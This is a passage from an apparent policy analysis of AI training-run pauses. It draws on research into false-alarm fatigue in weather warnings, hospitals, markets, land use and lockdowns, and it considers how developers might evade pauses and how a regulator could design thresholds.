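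*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports results from 354 University of Washington students who played the manager of a road-maintenance company for 60 nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and either spent $1,000 of play money on salt or risked a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most participants also received advice from a computer aid set to recommend salt at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, and some of these participants saw the probability too. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

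| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Warnings in 60 nights | False alarms | Freezing nights without a warning | Average trust (1 to 6) | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | $1,033 | $994 |
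| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | $1,042 | $997 |

The trust column combines participants who saw the probability with those who did not. LeClerc calculated the expected costs from the probability of freezing each night, so they reflect participants' choices rather than luck.

Always obeying the 10% aid would have had an expected cost of about $963 a night, compared with $1,138 for the 40% aid. But among people who received only advice, those with the 10% aid did worse than those with the 40% aid and no better than the control group. They ignored so many of its warnings that they lost the whole benefit of early advice. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that a cry-wolf effect can make a cautious threshold produce worse results than a less cautious one.

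The 40% aid succeeded even though people who had it followed its advice no more often than the control group's choices happened to agree with it. They did better than if they had always followed it, because they salted on some nights when it advised against salting. They trusted it at least as much as people trusted any other aid, although its advice was the worst to follow. A regulator that rarely ordered pauses might likewise earn trust while missing many dangerous runs, so surveys of public trust would be a poor guide to whether its threshold was right.

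Reducing false alarms by raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% saved $16 a night but made no statistically significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and stating the probability saved $59 a night and significantly increased compliance, though the increase in trust, from 2.42 to 2.83, was only marginally significant. LeClerc concluded that stating the probability was the better way to get people to heed warnings.

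The comparison somewhat favored stating probabilities, because raising the threshold reduced the share of warnings that were false only from 64% to 60%. In the 100-run example, the stricter test reduces it from 73% to 45%. LeClerc's result is a good reason to state probabilities, but it is weak evidence that a reduction this large would achieve little.

Stating the probability also did more to offset the cry-wolf effect than to remove it. It saved people between $39 and $59 a night at every threshold, and those with the 10% aid still did worst. Some of the benefit may have been unrelated to trust, since anyone who knew the probability could ignore the aid and salt at 20%. But giving both kinds of information also helped in another experiment with a similar choice between a small certain cost and a larger possible loss, where a forecast that combined a recommendation with a probability captured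 most of the benefits of each.

The most troubling result for AI pauses comes from an earlier version of LeClerc's task, in which salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 17%. When the chance was between about 17% and 23%, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only the temperature. They apparently took a low number as a reason to do nothing, even though the penalty was high enough to justify acting. The argument for pausing a run with a 2% chance of disaster is also that the harm would be severe enough to justify acting despite a low probability. Because 2% is much lower still, a regulator who announced it might persuade people that the pause was unnecessary.

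LeClerc suggested telling people how much more likely than usual the event was. In the 100-run example, a regulator could say that a flagged run was about 13 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one, which sounds more alarming than a 27% chance. This might make people overcautious, as relative risks did in medical research that LeClerc also cites. A regulator could publish both figures and explain how much harm it was trying to prevent.

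Trust may also be harder to rebuild than to lose. In another of LeClerc's experiments, some participants saw a series of inaccurate forecasts followed by more accurate ones, and their trust did not recover. A Bayesian listener would gradually regain trust as the record improved. If real listeners regain it more slowly, a new regulator has even more reason to be careful with its first few pauses.

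### From students to governments and developers

These experiments show that changing how an alarm system works can change people's behaviour, even within an hour, but they do not always isolate the effect of false alarms. LeClerc's higher thresholds reduced false alarms but also produced more misses and fewer warnings. A regulator who raised the threshold would face the same combination, so the results are useful for choosing a threshold. However, they cannot be used to estimate the harm done by one additional false alarm, which is a necessary input to the models for calculating when a pause is worth its effect on later pauses.

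The stakes were also very low. LeClerc paid participants $3 for reaching a target balance and $1 for every further $5,000 of play money. People might take a warning about a real disaster more seriously, although the modest effect of urgency in Bliss's experiment suggests that they would still discount unreliable alarms to some extent. On the other hand, LeClerc's participants paid for both the salt and the penalties, so they had a reason to balance the two. A developer would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so it has a stronger motive to dismiss the warning.

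Participants in Dixon and colleagues' experiment heard up to 72 alarms in 40 minutes. A regulator ordering 6.7 pauses a year would take nearly 11 years to reach that number. Annoyance from constant interruption would probably matter less with pauses so far apart, but developers would have time to lobby against the regime or learn to avoid it, which the students could not do in a single session.

Danger was also common in the laboratory. The gauge failed in half of Dixon and colleagues' rounds, and the temperature fell to freezing on 18 of LeClerc's 60 nights. False alarms never exceeded 75% of all alarms in Bliss's, Dixon's or LeClerc's experiments. The looser AI test's share of 73% is just within that range, but it would be far above it if dangerous runs were much rarer than 2 in 100. Any prediction for that case based on the students' behaviour would be a guess.

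Participants in Dixon's and LeClerc's experiments soon learned whether an alarm had been right, and they had no reason to suspect the computer of favouring a rival. Many AI pauses would end without anyone learning whether the alarm had been right, and a developer that suspected a competitor of requesting a pause could lose trust in the alarms much faster than these students did.

Governments and companies also make decisions differently from individuals. They can pay experts to examine a warning, which should protect them from the crude matching that Bliss observed. But those experts may not make the final decision. A company's engineers might find a warning convincing while its executives, remembering three costly pauses over false alarms, refuse to stop the run. Experiments on students working alone at computers could not reproduce that disagreement.

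## False alarms in hospitals, tornado warnings and evacuation orders

Nurses, doctors and coastal residents encounter real-world alarms over many years, and people can die if they ignore a correct one. Their behaviour is a better guide to repeated AI pauses than an hour-long laboratory experiment, but it is harder to interpret because places with many false alarms usually differ from places with few in other ways too.

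### Hospital alarms: too much work or too little belief

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. Most of these alarms require no action. Some are false, and others correctly report a change that soon ends by itself. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

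Such alarms could slow nurses down by adding to their workload or by making them doubt the alarms. An overworked nurse may believe an alarm but be busy with another patient, while a nurse who doubts it has time to respond but expects to find nothing wrong. Extra staff would help with the workload but would not make nurses trust the alarms.

In a study published in 2015, researchers observed 36 nurses for 210 hours in a children's intensive care unit and on a ward. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward were non-actionable. The researchers counted the non-actionable alarms each patient had set off in the previous two hours (fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80) and timed the nurse's response to the next one. Response times were longer in each higher group. The analysis allowed for differences between nurses, so the result is not simply due to slower nurses having patients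 with more alarms. But a patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours also makes a lot of work, which could itself slow responses, and the researchers wanted later studies to measure workload too.

For *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times grew by 15% with every hour of a nurse's shift and also varied with the number of patients per nurse. These results suggest that tiredness and workload affect response times.

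Yet the nurses took only 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm. They had learned which alarms to take seriously rather than to distrust them all. Urgency made much less difference to Bliss's students, perhaps because they had no experience of what an urgent alarm meant. A regulator might therefore keep its most serious pauses credible by giving them a clear label and using it rarely.

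*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for the causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinics' computers showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders, such as a notice that a patient was due for a vaccine. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders they received.

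Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder, so a heavy caseload does not explain the low acceptance rate. However, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any one of them. If the extra reminders caused the drop, increasing them from three to five per visit would halve the acceptance rate and reduce the total number accepted by about 18%.

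Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a rough measure of uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand. Clinicians may accept fewer reminders because they have learned that many are useless. But ignoring reminders could also lead to more repeats, since an ignored reminder is likely to come back.

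Time alone had little effect on acceptance. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had acceptance that peaked early and then dropped. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who come in late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

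Newer hospital research mostly confirms that frequent alarms are a burden. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff turned alarms off. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff described less fatigue from alerts that were of little use. One explained that they did not rely on those alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved". People who have stopped believing alerts can therefore seem free of fatigue, and a regulator that asked AI developers whether pauses were wearing them out could get a reassuring answer from companies that had stopped taking pauses seriously.

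The clinicians in Ancker's study typically received about 5,000 reminders and drug alerts a year, or 20 every working day. A few AI pauses a year could hardly overwhelm developers in the same way, so the main risk to their response is that they will stop believing the warnings.

The investigators could still have too much work. If the 6.7 pauses a year in the 100-run example each lasted 30 days and began at random times, about two in five would begin while another was still under way. A small team might then rush its checks or ask for renewals, and developers would have better reason to distrust the results.

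### Tornado warnings: a similar rate of false alarms

Tornado warnings are much closer to AI pauses in frequency, since they are rare in any one place. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, describes 2016 surveys in which the average respondent's county had received about 13 warnings in five years. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, almost the same as the 73% of pauses that are false alarms in the 100-run example.

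Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used casualty records from 1986 onwards to compare areas of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a higher share of warnings had been false, even after the authors controlled for tornado strength, tornado frequency and warning length. Deaths and injuries are the outcomes that matter most, and counting them does not depend on anyone's memory. But the records do not show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it, and areas with many false alarms might have had more casualties for some reason the model left out.

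Forecasters have since reduced false alarms by warning less readily. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters' skill had not changed but that they were using "a higher threshold for warning", so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons saw merit in the change because of the link between false alarms and deaths. A regulator that moved to the stricter test in the 100-run example would also be accepting more misses in the hope that the benefit of fewer false alarms would outweigh them.

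Issuing fewer warnings to preserve trust could fail if missed events also damage it. According to Lim and colleagues, Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond to future warnings.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, studied what people did in response to tornadoes and tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. Within weeks of each event, they interviewed residents by telephone, completing 804 interviews across 17 counties. Most respondents thought false alarms were rare, and about 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the areas had official false-alarm rates above 50%. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's official rate did not predict how common its residents thought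 false alarms were.

The official false alarm rate did predict how residents responded. In Trainor and colleagues' model, a rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing.

It is odd that people would respond to a false alarm rate they do not know. They may learn from wasted trips to the basement without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way. Everyone in a county has the same official rate, so the result depends on differences between only 17 counties. The model also did not control for the strength of each storm, which ranged from no tornado to an EF4, the second-highest rating. People may have done less where the weather looked less dangerous. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach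 took part.

In four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, Lim and colleagues found that neither the official false alarm rate for tornado warnings in a respondent's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of local warnings were false, when the true figure was about 87%, and their guesses did not correlate with the official rates for their counties.

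Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Trainor and colleagues. A rough calculation from Lim and colleagues' published results suggests that, for a false-alarm rate ten points higher, the odds of acting could plausibly be from 6% lower to 15% higher. An 18% fall is outside that range. But the two groups may have measured the same relationship over different ranges of false-alarm rates. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and few lived where most warnings had been right. If people stop losing patience once 80% of warnings are false, those in counties with rates of 85% and 95% will behave alike.

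Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted on warnings. They present this as evidence that fears of public complacency may be exaggerated. But acting on warnings may itself make people more aware of false alarms, because those who take shelter every time have more chances to notice that no tornado came. The respondents were also recalling their own behaviour, and some may have remembered acting more often than they did.

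### Hurricane evacuations that proved unnecessary

Leaving home for a hurricane disrupts people's lives far more than spending an hour in a basement, so it is a harder test of their patience with false alarms. In July 1996, South Carolina's governor ordered people to leave the coast ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The governor ordered another evacuation in September for Hurricane Fran, which also struck North Carolina.

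*Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports interviews that Dow and Susan Cutter began less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran, with 271 residents outside large shops in two South Carolina coastal towns. Of these residents, 42% had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the towns, and 60% evacuated for Fran. 76% made the same choice both times. Among those who said they would stay for the next hurricane, few gave earlier false alarms as a reason, and most thought their homes were safe.

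The obvious weakness is that Fran was the stronger storm. Without the false alarm in July, perhaps 70% would have left.

*Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker, 1997) allows a better comparison, although Baker did not set out to test the cry-wolf effect. It reports a telephone survey of about 400 people in each state. North Carolinians who left for Bertha had good reason to, because the storm hit their coast and caused insured losses of $135 million. If unnecessary evacuations stopped people from believing warnings, fewer South Carolinians should have been willing to leave again.

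| | Left for Bertha | Left for Fran | Left for Fran, among those who had left for Bertha |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina (Bertha missed) | 34% | 49% | 89% |
| North Carolina (Bertha hit) | 44% | 57% | 91% |

Evacuation rose slightly more in the state that Bertha had missed, and the two-point gap in the last column is well within the survey's margin of error. The comparison is imperfect because Fran also came closer to North Carolina and people were recalling both storms in January 1997. Still, these figures show no clear sign of harm from one false alarm.

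Dow and Baker disagree about how much officials influenced people. Dow reports that residents relied on the media, especially the Weather Channel, which showed each storm's strength and path. Between 15% and 18% of residents named the channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Dow concluded that officials had lost credibility, but the interviews began after both false alarms, so they could not measure officials' earlier credibility. In Baker's survey, 48% of South Carolinians who evacuated for Hurricane Fran gave officials' advice or orders as a reason. In the area nearest the sea, 81% of those who heard that they had to leave did so, compared with 44% of those who heard no official notice.

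If Dow is right, residents kept evacuating partly because they could judge the danger from sources like the Weather Channel, without trusting the governor. The public would have no comparable source for AI. If people stopped believing the regulator, they would have to rely mainly on developers' accounts of their own models, or on tests by outsiders with limited access.

One or two false alarms may be too few to make people stop heeding warnings. Dow and Cutter (2000), in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, followed 123 residents of Horry County, where hurricanes had repeatedly threatened the coast and then come ashore farther north. Most had been advised to evacuate at least five times in their lives. Of these residents, 38% evacuated for Bertha, 46% for Fran, 44% for Bonnie (1998) and 84% for Floyd (1999), whose peak winds were much stronger than the others'. For two weaker storms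 in 1999, 17% and 7% evacuated. People seem to have responded to each storm's strength and not to the number of earlier false alarms.

These residents had volunteered for follow-up surveys and were probably unusually interested in hurricanes. A separate telephone survey found an evacuation rate of 62% in Horry County for Floyd. The near misses did affect some people, since about a quarter of the few who stayed and explained why gave past experience as their main reason. *Complacency Isn't the Only Reason People Don't Evacuate for Hurricanes* (Morgan, 2019) reports that twenty years later, during Hurricane Dorian, more people stayed than left in some South Carolina evacuation zones. Low evacuation rates alone cannot show whether earlier false alarms caused people to stay.

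During the Hurricane Floyd evacuation, some 100-mile journeys took more than 15 hours. Yet 83% to 87% of respondents in Dow and Cutter's two surveys thought the evacuation had been the right response, given what they knew before landfall or how uncertain the storm's path was.

### Which of these conditions AI pauses share

No single warning system is a close match for AI pauses, but each shares some of their features.

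| | Hospital alarms | Tornado warnings | Hurricane evacuation orders | Provisional AI pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Thousands a year for each clinician | Two or three a year in a southeastern county | Up to a few a year on an exposed coast | 6.7 a year in the 100-run example |
| Cost of complying | Minutes | Usually less than an hour | Days away from home | Weeks or months of lost training |
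| Who suffers most if a real alarm is ignored | The patient | The person who ignores it | The person who ignores it | Mostly people outside the company |
| Evidence that people can check | The patient's condition | The sky and local weather reports | The storm's path on television | Test results, mostly in the developer's hands |

The frequency of alarms helps explain why hospitals show the clearest signs of fatigue. Hospital staff face so many alarms that they must ignore some to do their jobs, while someone who hears two tornado warnings a year can easily respond to both. Judged by frequency alone, the storm research is a better guide to AI pauses than the hospital research, and it gives more reason for optimism.

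AI companies would have much more reason to fight a system of pauses than any single household has to fight tornado warnings, because the cost of complying would be shared by far fewer parties. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, at a cost of $2.7 billion. That comes to less than an hour a year per person. The cost of a pause would fall on one company, or on a few if developers of similar models had to stop together.

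However, the Floyd evacuation shows that people will support an expensive precaution if they are the ones it protects. Lim and colleagues' respondents said they felt relief and gratitude when a tornado warning proved false, and no more anger than during the warning itself. If investigators cleared a developer's run after 30 days, the developer might be relieved that its model was safe, but it would also have lost a month to its competitors. The public, which a pause protects at little direct cost, may respond more like the coastal residents. Repeated false alarms could therefore turn developers against a regime while most voters still supported it.

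Near misses also help keep people's trust. South Carolinians could watch Bertha damage the next state, so they knew the hurricane had been real and the governor had reason to worry. But according to Dillon's *Close encounters*, whether a near miss makes people more likely to prepare for the next disaster depends partly on the kind of near miss. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them mentioned lies.

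After an AI pause, the regulator may have no damage elsewhere to cite as evidence that the danger was real. If investigators find that a test was faulty, critics can say that the regulator should have known. The closest equivalent to Hurricane Bertha would be a similar model that caused harm elsewhere after its developer refused to pause.

Finally, most people have only a vague idea of how often tornado warnings are wrong. The National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning proves false, and Lim and colleagues' respondents underestimated the false alarm rate by more than half. An AI regulator could not count on such ignorance, because there would be few pauses, developers would remember each one, and any company that had lost a month's work could publicise the regulator's record. Publishing the evidence that justified each pause at the time might persuade people that a mistaken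 pause was reasonable, but it might not make them comply with the next one. In Trainor and colleagues' model, people who considered false alarms reasonable were no more likely to act on a tornado warning than those who considered them unjustified.

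## How people react to repeated stoppages in markets, land use and public health

Obeying an order to stop a training run is a much greater burden than obeying a tornado warning, and it mostly benefits other people. Stock traders, forest owners and people under lockdown have faced orders closer to this kind. Many acted before an order could apply to them. Others complied less as the months passed, or pressed politicians to remove the power to issue such orders.

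### Traders who rush to beat a halt

A stock-market circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall by a set amount. The United States adopted one in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, to give investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. Like a provisional pause, it stops a valuable activity at early signs of trouble. Traders can also anticipate a halt, because they know the limit and can watch prices approach it.

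China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, a few months after a crash in which the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, lost 45% of its value. If the index moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed for the day. The index fell through both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January. Regulators then suspended the rule. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the time of each halt, from which the speed of the falls can be worked out:

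| | 4 January 2016 | 7 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Trading time before the 5% halt | 132 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Trading time between reopening and the 7% closure | About 6 minutes | About 1 minute |

Traders may have learned on the first day that a closure could soon follow a halt, and so sold faster on the second day. But two days are too few to rule out other reasons for the faster fall in prices.

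The prospect of a trading halt can lead people to trade in ways that trigger it sooner, which economists call the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed how this could arise. Someone who needs to sell many shares would normally spread the sales over time. If a halt might leave them stuck with the shares, they sell sooner, and the extra selling can push the price towards the limit that triggers a halt.

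In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found a magnet effect in a model where investors trade to share risk. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explain the steps in an earlier draft. Optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares. If the news gets worse while the market is closed, they cannot sell and might be unable to repay their loans, so they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before it closes. Pessimists must buy those shares, and the price falls to what pessimists will pay, however small their share of the market's wealth. Because investors foresee this, they start reducing their borrowing while the price is still above the limit. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the limit and generally grows as it gets closer.

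The draft also warns that data from before a circuit breaker existed will understate how often it will be triggered, because the rule changes how people trade. The estimate of 6.7 pauses a year in the 100-run example could be too low for the same reason, since it leaves out any change in which models developers train, or how they train them, once developers can be stopped.

Evidence for the magnet effect in China is suggestive. Jian and colleagues compared the four days with the circuit breaker to the ten trading days before it, using minute-by-minute prices of stock-index futures, which are contracts to trade the index at a later date. Prices jumped suddenly in 10 of 624 minutes with the rule (1.60%) and in 13 of 2,700 minutes without it (0.48%). The average jump was also larger with the rule, at 0.21% compared with 0.08%. Jumps became more likely as the index approached the limit, but not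 in a control period when the index moved just as far without a circuit breaker. Traders' demand for immediate deals rose before the halts while the supply of offers stayed about the same, as one would expect in a rush to sell.

However, Jian and colleagues found no increase near the limit in the two measures that most earlier researchers had used, the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility. Their positive result depends on ten jumps in four days, so a few unusual minutes could have produced much of it.

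Evidence from the United States is mixed. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Chen and colleagues examined US stock-index futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility and trading increased as the market neared its limit. This fits their model, although large falls tend to bring heavy trading with or without a circuit breaker.

The US stock market fell by 7%, the limit that triggers a trading halt, four times in ten days in March 2020. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' trade body, reports that traders held back from aggressive trading just before those halts instead of rushing to trade. Exchanges have an interest in defending their rules, but other work is also fairly favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that the halts made prices more volatile just after reopening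 but encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices fell faster as they approached the limit, but also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's finding that the market steadied near that level on three of the four days.

The spacing of the limits may explain why China's experience was so much worse. In China, a fall of only two more percentage points after the first halt closed the market, so anyone who returned from the 15-minute break had good reason to sell at once. In the United States, the second halt comes at 13%, six points below the first. The one earlier US halt, in October 1997, was more like the Chinese ones. Prices reached a second limit 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the authorities later set the limits much further apart.

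Chen thinks China's 5% limit was too tight for a market whose prices normally move a lot. He also advises regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on price alone. The equivalent for AI would be to pause a run for what the model does, not only for how much computation it has used.

### Landowners who cut trees before the woodpeckers came

The US Endangered Species Act forbids people to harm a listed species or damage its habitat, but it does not restrict owners of suitable land where the species does not yet live. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, and federal guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the timber income lost on 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. An owner who feared the birds' arrival could legally prevent it by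 cutting the pines first.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners cut trees early to avoid restrictions under the Act, using records of 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. They compared plots near many woodpecker colonies with plots near few or none, controlling for the age, value and species of the trees and the quality of the land. For 50-year-old trees, the chance of harvest was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171 colonies. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger.

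Some owners may have reacted much more strongly than the average. Lueck and Michael thought it more likely that a few owners changed their plans completely than that all of them harvested slightly early. If only one owner in ten switched from cutting trees at 70 years to 40, the average harvest age would fall by three years. One well-known owner, Ben Cone, lowered the age at which he cut his trees from 80 years to 40.

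Early cutting destroyed a large amount of habitat compared with what the law protected. Lueck and Michael estimated that in the Sandhills, the region with the most woodpeckers, it removed enough forest for between 21 and 67 colonies under ideal conditions. About 84 colonies lived on private land there in the early 1980s. The law may still have saved more habitat than was lost to early cutting, because nobody knows how much forest the owners of the land with those colonies would otherwise have cut.

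Areas with many woodpeckers could differ in ways that the study did not measure. The number of colonies within five miles also had no statistically significant effect. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots were already restricted, so their owners could no longer cut. Zhang also found, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber and to clear whole stands.

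Landowners sometimes reacted to an announcement alone. After North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months, according to a 1999 newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, cutting down mature pines after federal officials told them that mapmakers were looking for habitat to protect.

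The practice of cutting early may also be reversible. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper by Lueck and Michael (2004), found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s. By then the federal wildlife agency had roughly halved the amount of old pine that owners had to protect for each woodpecker colony. In 1995 it also began its Safe Harbor programme, under which owners who agree to protect a base population of woodpeckers face no further restrictions if more arrive. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that cheaper and more predictable rules reduced evasion.

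### How developers might evade a pause before it comes

The following possibilities are inferences from the behaviour of traders and landowners. According to Lueck and Michael, landowners cut early because they know more about their land than regulators do and can act first. A developer has the same advantages with its own training run.

A developer's simplest response would be to rush. Suppose a 90-day run faces an official test on day 75. If training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a developer with 50% more chips could finish on day 60. The regulator would then face a completed model, which the developer might already be using. Rushing would also leave the developer less time for its own safety checks. A developer might be most tempted to rush just after a short pause, when it has restarted the run but expects another order, much like a Chinese trader returning from the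 15-minute halt.

Developers could also split a training run to stay below a regulatory threshold, just as landowners avoid restrictions by keeping their trees too young for woodpeckers. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A developer planning a run of 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> might instead train five models with 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations each and try to combine them. The result would probably be weaker than a single large model, which makes splitting less appealing. A regulator could also count related runs as one, if it could identify them.

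Third, developers might move their runs elsewhere. In Subrahmanyam's model with two linked markets, traders leave the larger market for the smaller one when they expect a halt. Volatility then falls in the larger market and rises in the smaller one. If developers moved their riskiest runs abroad, a national regulator would likewise see fewer alarms at home and might conclude that its policy was working.

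Finally, developers could avoid producing evidence that might trigger a pause, or hide it. Some American landowners reportedly killed endangered animals in secret before officials could find them, a practice known as "shoot, shovel, and shut up". A developer could similarly skip a test that its model might fail, or run the test and not disclose the result.

Whether evasion is worthwhile depends partly on how often pauses happen and how long they last. In the 100-run example, each run has a 6.7% chance of a pause. If a pause lasts 30 days, the average expected delay is two days per run, so a developer has little reason to spend much on evasion. If each failed test stops five similar runs, the chance rises to about one in three and the expected delay to ten days. If renewals then extend the average pause to 90 days, the expected delay is 30 days, and a developer could justify spending a lot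 to move its runs abroad. The incentive would be the same if every pause were justified, because the developer would lose the same time.

Evasion would also distort the regime's record, because the developers with the most to fear from a test are those who suspect their models would rightly fail it. Suppose half of the dangerous runs in the example move out of the regulator's reach and all the safe runs stay. The test then catches 0.9 dangerous runs a year instead of 1.8, but still wrongly flags 4.9 safe ones. The confirmation rate falls from 27% to about 16%, and critics could mistake the drop for a sign that the regulator overreacts, as they could when early repairs lower the rate.

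Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to rush a run past the limit, but it might not reduce evasion overall. Traders knew where the limit was and reacted mainly as prices approached it. Forest owners did not know whether woodpeckers would ever arrive, and some cut down anything that might attract them. Developers who could not tell what would trigger a pause might similarly avoid testing and record-keeping altogether. An alternative, modelled on the Safe Harbor programme, is to offer developers certainty. For example, those that meet agreed conditions could be promised no second pause on the same ground for some time, which would work like a cooling-off period.

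### Compliance during long lockdowns

COVID-19 lockdowns show how people behave during a stoppage they cannot avoid. Joshi and Musalem (2021), in *Lockdowns may lose up to half of their impact on mobility*, studied stay-at-home orders in 113 countries. People travelled much less when an order began, but on average up to half of that reduction may have disappeared within a month.

*Lockdown Fatigue* (Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio, 2021) found that tightening restrictions also reduced deaths by less after a country had spent 120 days under strict rules than at the beginning, and that the effect lost statistical significance sooner. The paper used data from 152 countries up to the end of 2020 and counted a day as strict if the country scored at least 70 on a 100-point index of how strict its rules were.

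The paper's title attributes this to fatigue, but its other results make that explanation less certain. If people had simply stopped obeying, the same rules should have reduced travel to work by much less after 120 days of strict restrictions. The reduction was somewhat smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect on the virus's reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, did not differ significantly either.

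Goldstein and colleagues also found that a given fall in travel to work prevented fewer deaths later in the pandemic. They suggest that people had grown tired of other precautions, such as masks and keeping their distance. They acknowledge that better testing and treatment may instead have left fewer deaths for a lockdown to prevent.

Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) analysed survey answers from 238,797 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020, along with travel and policy data for 124 countries. Mask wearing rose steadily throughout, which suggests it is a poor example of fatigue. Physical distancing declined, but the decline slowed over time and partly reversed. Petherick and colleagues distinguish between an easy precaution that becomes a habit and a demanding one that gets harder to bear.

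AI developers could get into the habit of sending test results to a regulator, but stopping a run would be expensive every time. A regulator that measured compliance by counting reports might therefore miss a growing reluctance to stop. This is again an inference, and the surveys relied on self-reported behaviour.

Some psychologists dispute the idea of pandemic fatigue. Reicher and Drury argue in *Pandemic fatigue?* that people in Britain who broke the rules did so because of practical obstacles, not because they had lost the will to comply. If this is also true of AI developers, it strengthens the case for compensating them for pauses.

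Reicher and Drury also describe how a belief in fatigue can do harm. People in Britain used it to argue for delaying restrictions in March 2020 and again that October, after the government's scientific advisers had called for a short lockdown on 21 September. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by holding back a justified pause to save developers' patience for a later one.

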